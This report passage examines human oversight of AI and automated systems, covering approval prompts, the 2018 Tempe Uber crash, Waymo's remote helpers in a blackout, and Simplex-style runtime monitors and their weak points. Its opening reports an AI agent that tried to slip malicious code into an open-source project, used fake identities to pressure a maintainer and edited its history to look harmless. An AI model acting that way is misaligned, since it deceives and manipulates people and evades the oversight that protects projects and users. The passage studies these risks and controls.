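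In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project through a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if a project maintainer accepts it. The agent researched the maintainers, created fake online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

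The maintainer refused the code. As Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported, the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

On the four conditions, this maintainer was in a much better position than a programmer with a permission prompt. The maintainer could read the proposed code instead of relying on the agent's description. Rejecting a stranger's contribution delayed none of the maintainer's own work, and the project would stay as it was unless someone acted. The maintainer also had strong reason to protect the project.

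One refusal does not show how often maintainers would refuse, and an agent can send the same code to many projects. If every maintainer independently refused 95% of such requests, an agent that tried 20 projects would still have a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

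### Fewer and weightier approvals

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, an obvious remedy is to ask them less often and only about actions that matter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some outright. Alternatively, the person can approve a plan instead of each step.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect, consisting of the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study and the gap between rejected prompts and rejected plans. Yan's direct test counts against it. One group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than participants who had to approve each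 action.

Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, so the rules themselves were not the main problem. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most of the bad actions back to them for a decision. They saw fewer prompts, but the remaining ones were no easier to judge. When Yan included the time needed to set the rules, total oversight time was not reliably lower.

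Approving a plan has a different weakness, which is that the agent may not follow it. The user in the invoice example would rightly have approved a plan to send the auditor a summary. The danger came later, when the agent departed from the plan, so something still has to check that the agent keeps to it.

Asking for approval less often is easiest to defend where people can undo mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests checkpoints and rollback, so that developers do not have to catch every problem beforehand. They still have to notice problems afterwards, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. For actions that nobody can undo, a person's full attention may be worth the interruption. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

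### Independent context

The best direct evidence for any of these remedies is about what the person sees. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The facts on the fuller screens came from a recorder that logged the agent's actual commands and their effects, not from the agent's account of them.

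| What the screen showed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the command as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log, in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

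The fullest screen more than halved the miss rate, mostly by adding information. Reorganising the same facts around their consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With the fullest screen, people also refused more harmless requests, took about twice as long as with the bare prompt and reported a heavier workload. These drawbacks are acceptable for ten approvals a day, but not for several hundred.

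Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about one in four unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. The experiment also assumed that every statement on the screen was correct. In a separate test, the underlying monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A person who relies on the screen will probably miss most of the violations that the monitor misses.

More information does not help if people can't find the part that matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in a wordy display of an agent's steps.

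For radiologists, independent context can mean reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues list this among several ideas for keeping the AI's answer from anchoring the person's. They cite evidence that making people think about a case for a while before they decide partly counters anchoring, although people like the system less. In the Nottingham figures, readers without AI found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed. This suggests that reading first could recover much of the loss if radiologists kept to their own judgement after seeing the tool's. But it would also lose most of the time the tool might save.

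### Planted test cases

An organisation can also plant wrong outputs in ordinary work and count how many of them people catch. Anthropic's study shows how to do this safely with a coding agent, by changing the text of the approval prompt without changing the command behind it. A hospital could insert scans with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong AI verdict, then correct each record before it affects a patient.

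Planted cases are a good way to measure the miss rate of the people who do the job, with their own workload and tools. The estimate is rough unless there are many planted cases. If a department plants 100 wrong verdicts and its staff catch 14, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 22%. The department should also count how often staff reject correct verdicts, because staff who have learned to expect traps may start rejecting good advice.

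Planted cases may also keep people alert, but this is less certain. Sterz and colleagues report that training that shows people a system's errors can help them spot such errors later, but that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies. Planted cases would also make errors less rare, which should reduce learned carelessness, though none of the experiments on approval prompts or mammograms described here tested this. A department that plants cases can compare its catch rate in the first month with the rate six months later.

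## Can a person watch an AI and take over in time?

A person can usually take over from an AI in time if the hazard develops over minutes, or if the machine can stop somewhere safe and wait. When a hazard allows only a few seconds, a person watching the machine is an unreliable backup. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software relied on its operator to handle the emergency, but she was looking at her phone. Remote helpers often have more time, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's helpers received more requests than they could answer promptly.

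### Four steps and a time limit

Under human command, the AI waits for an answer. In monitoring with backup, the AI is already acting, and the hazard gets closer while the person thinks. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The machine then needs time to respond, as a car does after someone presses the brake. The person therefore has to act early enough for the correction to work before the harm occurs.

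*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, gives real figures for this calculation. An attentive driver would have been able to see the pedestrian once the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact, at about 44 mph. The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so the investigators calculated that a driver had just under two seconds to see her, understand that she was crossing and start braking hard. A driver who spotted her as early as the car's sensors did would have had 3.5 seconds.

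The operator had taken over once before on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. That was a routine handover, so she may have had no reason to hurry, and one measurement isn't enough to judge how fast people usually are. Still, three seconds is longer than she would have had after the curve, and in the emergency no alarm sounded until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

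Understanding an unfamiliar situation can take much longer than reaching for a control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

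Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, concluded from this that people can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. By that standard, Uber should not have relied on a person as the last defence in a car travelling at 44 mph.

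### The Tempe crash, second by second

Uber's self-driving division was testing its software in a modified Volvo on a fixed route. One operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there were street lights but no crosswalk.

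| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; the predicted path switches between standing still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
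| 2.6 to 2.5 | The classification changes to bicycle, with a predicted path along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The classification returns to bicycle, now directly in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
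| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering disengages the software | Turns the wheel; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever the classification changed, so after each change it had no record that the pedestrian had been moving steadily toward the car's lane.

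Uber had also limited how the software could respond, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterward, it could brake up to the limit only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the impact.

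Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian when the one-second wait began. At the maximum braking that Uber allowed, it needed about 87 feet to stop, so the software could not have avoided the collision within its limits even without the wait.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was active. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, the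 standard car either avoided a crash dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber was therefore depending on an operator whose phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she looked down toward the phone 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her over it. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors.

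The operator's behaviour was a foreseeable problem. Uber seldom reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators, but it still caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. In autumn 2017 it also replaced its two-person crews with single operators, partly to run more cars.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and limited test speeds to 25 mph. The software could now predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Many of these changes made the car less dependent on the operator,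 which probably helps more than telling operators again to pay attention.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She bases this on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. She concludes that an automatic alarm that makes a sound has to do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults. But someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working, and a person who has seen it work for months is unlikely to be checking.

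The half-hour limit doesn't explain the Tempe crash, because the operator had re-engaged the system only 19 minutes earlier and had been looking down repeatedly since the start of the trip. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less carefully than the task requires. It resembles the learned carelessness that makes programmers approve prompts without reading them. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she was used to trips where nothing went wrong.

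Fading attention and deliberate distraction need different remedies. Shorter shifts can help someone whose attention fades despite their efforts, but they won't stop an operator who starts a television show at the beginning of a trip. A camera that detects when the operator looks away from the road, and sounds an alarm within a second or two, addresses that behaviour more directly, but it can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

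Bainbridge also mentions the older method of making operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals. People can copy numbers without noticing what they mean, so a full logbook doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention.

### Rare, hard cases and too little practice

Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person gets less practice from routine cases and takes over only when something unusual has happened. Taking over may therefore require more skill than the old job did, even though the person now has less skill.

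She gives an example from process control. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, such as a higher temperature, with a few well-judged adjustments. An inexperienced operator overshoots and then overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. A formerly skilled operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

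Knowledge of the system fades too. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a pump slowly loses pressure, for example, an automatic controller may compensate by running it harder, so the readings look normal until the pump can't run any harder. The person then has to take over with no spare capacity left. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual corrections as well as unusual readings.

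Bainbridge argues mainly from examples and earlier research, and she doesn't measure how much skill people lose. Her argument applies best to takeovers that need a practised skill or a good understanding of the current situation. Pressing a stop button needs much less of either. She thought shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medical researchers have begun to look for this loss of skill directly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres switched the tool on or off according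 to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

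These figures fit Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational and other changes happened at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that the heavier workload may have contributed to the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients in the second period may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

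The examinations done with AI in the second period support this caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that if regular AI use makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate how much the AI helps.

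Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had about 28 years' experience on average, and the study covered only about three months after the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not distort their results, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a short period. That also makes it less likely that their skills decayed. The doctors may instead have concentrated less when the tool was off, as the researchers suggest.

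To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge recommends letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or practice on a simulator. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. If AI caused the decline, that much practice did not prevent it. A hospital could track each doctor's detection rate on days without AI, starting before it introduces the tool.

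Simulators remain useful where practising on the real system would be dangerous, as with emergency braking. They can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

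### Helpers at a distance

Robotaxi companies have moved much of the human backup out of the car. With remote assistance, when a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it can send a request to a helper elsewhere, who looks at the situation and answers. This suits a person better than watching an empty road, because the car signals when it needs attention. The car can also stand still while it waits, which gives the helper more time than the operator had in Tempe. But the helper can't correct a mistake if the car never detects that it needs help.

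On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the robotaxi company's account. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and those waiting for answers added to the congestion.

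The number of successful crossings doesn't show how many cars got stuck. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but still endanger other people, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it.

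Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first.

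### When every car needs help at once

A shared backup can run out quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help every 100 minutes. On average, 1,000 × 1 ÷ 100, or 10, helpers would be busy at any moment. The company would need a few more than that because requests don't arrive evenly.

If a power cut makes each car need help every 10 minutes, the company needs 1,000 × 1 ÷ 10, or 100 helpers. If it still has only 10, they can answer 10 requests a minute, while the cars at first send 100. The queue grows until about 900 cars are standing still, each waiting about 90 minutes for one minute of help. Doubling the staff to 20 only reduces the wait to about 40 minutes.

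Ten helpers can normally support 1,000 cars because the cars run into trouble at different times. In a city-wide power cut, many cars need help at once. The company could keep 100 helpers on duty every day, but 90 of them would usually have nothing to do. It could also train other staff to help in an emergency, or take cars off the road before the queue grows.

Waymo's software update reduces the number of requests, which is the easiest part of the calculation to change. In the example, 10 helpers would be enough again if the cars went back to asking every 100 minutes. But the update also removes some human checks at intersections where the traffic lights have failed. Waymo introduced those checks as a precaution during its early deployment and now considers them poorly suited to a larger fleet. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how often a helper rejected what the car was about to do. If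 that almost never happened, the cars lose little protection by asking less often.

A disaster can also make each request take longer. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. A helper handling one car may be unable to free it until someone moves another. In the example, if the average request took three minutes instead of one, the company would need 300 helpers.

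The connection to the helpers can fail too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. The same event could therefore make a car need more help and cut it off from the helpers. More helpers would not solve that problem, so the car needs a way to get out of traffic by itself.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, argues that regulators should require a company that handles a blackout badly to prove that it can handle an earthquake. That proof would include the number of remote helpers per car, which Waymo declined to disclose at the March hearing.

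## How can a simple monitor and a backup controller keep an opaque AI safe?

A simple monitor can keep an opaque AI safe by handing control to a simpler, verified backup controller while the backup can still prevent the harm. This works even if nobody understands the AI, but engineers need to define the danger exactly, measure how close it is and know what the backup can do about it. They can do this for an aircraft about to hit the ground, and largely for a car approaching a parked truck, but not for a missed tumour.

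Runtime assurance can provide the automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for processes that can fail within seconds, even when nobody can verify the main controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical machines. The design has four parts. An unverified controller, in this case the AI, does the job. A verified backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. A monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and a switch connects one controller or the other to the machine.

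The parts repeat the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The AI proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates where that command could take the machine by the next cycle.
4. The monitor checks whether the backup could still reach a safe state from there.
5. If it could, the switch passes on the AI's command. Otherwise it passes on the backup's.

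The fourth step enforces the design's invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every later step keeps true. The AI keeps control only while the backup could reach a safe state from any state the AI's next action might lead to.

The monitor must check whether the machine can still avoid an accident, as well as whether one has already happened. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car is still in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but braking can't prevent the crash. The safe states are only those allowed states from which the car can still stop.

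*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) puts this in mathematical form. Let s be the machine's state, f(s, a) the next state after action a, and β(s) the action the backup would take. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves under the backup's control, so if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R. The monitor switches to the backup whenever the AI's proposed action would take the machine outside R.

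The proof of safety assumes that the machine starts inside R. In each cycle, either the AI's action or the backup's action keeps it in R, so it never leaves R, which contains no unsafe states. The proof does not depend on how the AI chose its action, so it holds equally for a neural network, a human or a random-number generator.

Verifying the monitor gets no harder as the AI grows more complex. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers also don't have to repeat this verification when they change the AI, which helps companies that retrain their AI often. The researchers still want some confidence in the AI itself, in addition to runtime assurance.

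The AI must also have no way to disable or delay the monitor. Nesti and colleagues run the AI and the monitor on one chip but separate them with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated compartments. One compartment runs the neural network under Linux, and the other holds the monitor, the backup and the connections to the sensors and motors. If the network's output arrives too late, the monitor can switch to the backup. They tested this design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, where the backup contained the network's faults.

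### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a parked truck, and the backup brakes in a straight line. Phan and colleagues use the same example with a rover, whose braking distance is v²/(2a) at speed v and deceleration a. A real car also travels some distance before the brakes act. If t is the total delay, including the wait for the monitor's next check, the monitor has to switch to the backup when the distance to the truck falls to

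d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 8 m before the brakes act and 33 m while braking, for a total of about 41 m. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 67 m and the total is about 75 m. A one-second wait like the one in Uber's software would add 20 m to either total.

The engineers have to choose a value for *a* before they know how slippery the road will be. If they choose 6 and the road allows only 3, the monitor switches at 41 m and the car hits the truck at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If they choose 3 and the road allows 6, the car is safe, but the backup takes over 33 m earlier than it needs to. If the AI had planned to change lanes 60 m before the truck, the backup would already have taken over, and the car would stop behind the truck.

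The cautious choice can also mean driving more slowly. A car whose sensors detect obstacles only up to 41 m ahead could travel at 20 m/s if the monitor were designed for braking of 6 m/s², but at less than 15 m/s if it were designed for 3 m/s². The car has to keep to the lower speed on dry days too, unless the engineers find a reliable way to measure the road's grip.

The guarantee is a proof about a mathematical model of the car, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds when the real machine departs significantly from the model. Engineers can use a model that covers a range of behaviour, from good tyres to bad ones, but then they have to design the monitor for the bad ones. The formula in the example also assumes that the truck stays still and that the AI doesn't accelerate during the delay.

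### Smaller interventions and handing back control

Engineers can make the safety system interfere less with the AI without moving the safety boundary. Some systems use a filter that changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching entirely to the backup controller. For example, if the AI commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² near the limit, the filter might reduce it to 0.5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a second family of runtime assurance, alongside Simplex.

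In the traditional Simplex design, the backup also stays in control for good after a switch, which is safe but ends the trip. Phan and colleagues return control to the AI when a simulation shows that it would not trigger the monitor again for a set number of steps, or when the machine is far enough inside the boundary. The margin prevents rapid switching. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between controllers can itself make a machine unstable if engineers don't handle it properly.

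Phan and colleagues also found that an AI trained behind such a guard can keep proposing dangerous actions. They used two methods to train networks to balance a pendulum. In one, the backup replaced each dangerous action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the dangerous action it had proposed. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the networks trained on the backup's corrections proposed an unrecoverable action every time, while those trained with penalties never did. A likely reason is that the first group's training data left out their own mistakes. A developer who measures only how safely the guarded system behaves would not notice the difference.

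### The F-16 system that takes the controls

The F-16 system described by Hobbs and Li, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already uses this design, with a human pilot in the AI's place. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If a collision is imminent, the system pulls the aircraft up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

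The system is designed to act at the last instant. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says it should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so earlier interventions would disrupt normal flying. Engineers can set the switching point this late because they know accurately how fast an F-16 can pull out of a dive.

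Hobbs and colleagues describe one rescue in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded just before 11,000 feet, followed by a pull-up warning at around 8,000. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed orders to recover as the student passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Neither the warnings nor the instructor could move the controls, but Auto GCAS could, and it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

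Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots, who were flying in 12 F-16s, according to Lockheed Martin. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated document from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. A US Air Force tester quoted by DefenceTalk counted 34 F-16 crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, before the system existed.

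These figures make a strong case, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of crashes that happened with the system working. AFRL, a developer of the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of these accidents. A few of the rescued pilots might also have recovered without it. In December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, then woke after repeated calls from a fellow pilot and flew home, as reported in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). His aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. But the system activates only at the last instant, so few of the pilots it rescued would have had time left to wake up.

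The published count may also be out of date. Hobbs and Li gave a figure of 13 pilots in 2023, and in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division still spoke of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Other forces are adopting the system. Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two types of carrier aircraft.

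### Checking the plan instead of the backup

An F-16's pull-up is simple enough to verify in advance. For many machines, engineers have no direct method of building a backup they can prove safe, especially when the equations of motion are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. The backup can be another neural network, and it can make mistakes, because the monitor checks each plan it produces before relying on it.

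In each cycle the AI proposes one command, and the backup writes a complete plan that begins with it. For a car, the plan might be to follow the AI's steering for a tenth of a second, then pull over and stop. The monitor simulates the plan. If the machine stays safe during the plan and after it ends, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the last plan that passed, so the machine always has an approved plan to follow.

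Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the AI and the backup produce, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never approves an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every new plan would meet the condition on the monitor, but the AI would then never control the machine. So they also prove that the AI keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the backup always finds one, and the monitor always recognises it.

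They also simulated groups of F-16s controlled by imperfect neural networks. When the networks flew the aircraft directly across a circle, two collided. With the monitor in place, all 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

Black-Box Simplex moves the difficult work from design to operation, when the machine has to simulate the future accurately in a fraction of a second. The monitor and its model of the machine still have to be correct. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model overly burdensome, since conventional control engineering requires one too. That is reasonable for an aircraft's own motion, but less so for the behaviour of other drivers.

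### When the monitor has to see

The braking formula needs the distance to the obstacle. Auto GCAS gets the equivalent figure from GPS and its terrain map, but a map can't show where other aircraft are. In 2017, AFRL flight-tested a version that also avoids mid-air collisions. Several years later it still could not put this version into service because the aircraft lacked a suitably fast, encrypted data link for sharing their position, speed and altitude.

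Pedestrians don't transmit their positions, so a car's monitor has to find them with cameras, radar or lidar, and engineers often need machine learning to interpret the sensor data. The monitor then depends on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use large AI models, and they acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the list of objects a monitor works from. Even a perfectly verified monitor will calculate that the road is clear if that list omits a pedestrian.

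Bad inputs can also defeat a monitor that contains no machine learning. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS disappeared at night. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. Many people blamed the lack of Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system could not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it uses that computer's data.

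### A monitor that only needs to know something is there

One reply is to give the monitor an easier perception task than the AI's. To avoid hitting an object, the monitor doesn't have to identify it as a truck or a bicycle. An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses this idea. Its monitor uses a conventional geometric method to detect solid objects in lidar measurements. Engineers have worked out that this method is certain to detect any obstacle whose height y, at distance x, satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings.

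That formula limits the car's speed. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m, the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle 0.5 m high from 40 m away. With a 0.4-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from just under 20 m/s. If it also has to stop for obstacles 0.3 m high, which the monitor is certain to detect only within 20 m, the limit falls to about 13 m/s.

However, this monitor has no information about lanes, so it can make the car stop for an object that is merely close to its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the monitor use some of the AI's own outputs. This team, which includes Sha, who began the Simplex work, is different from the Bansal and colleagues who tested explanations. Safety standards normally forbid this kind of sharing, so the team worked out when it leaves the original guarantee intact.

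Their rule depends on how information flows through the AI. The monitor guards against errors in the AI's obstacle detection. It may use the AI's lane detection, because neither function feeds into the other. It may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, such as an early image-processing step, because one fault there could cause errors in both the AI and the monitor. For now, the team also excludes outputs that come after obstacle detection, leaving them for future work.

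When the monitor has lane information, it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The team tested this in simulation by making the AI ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes past the next-lane obstacle |
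|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

No car hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both guarded cars stopped safely but never finished the route. Synergistic Simplex can also pass information about the obstacle back to the AI so that it can plan a way around. In a separate simulator whose planning software could use that information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

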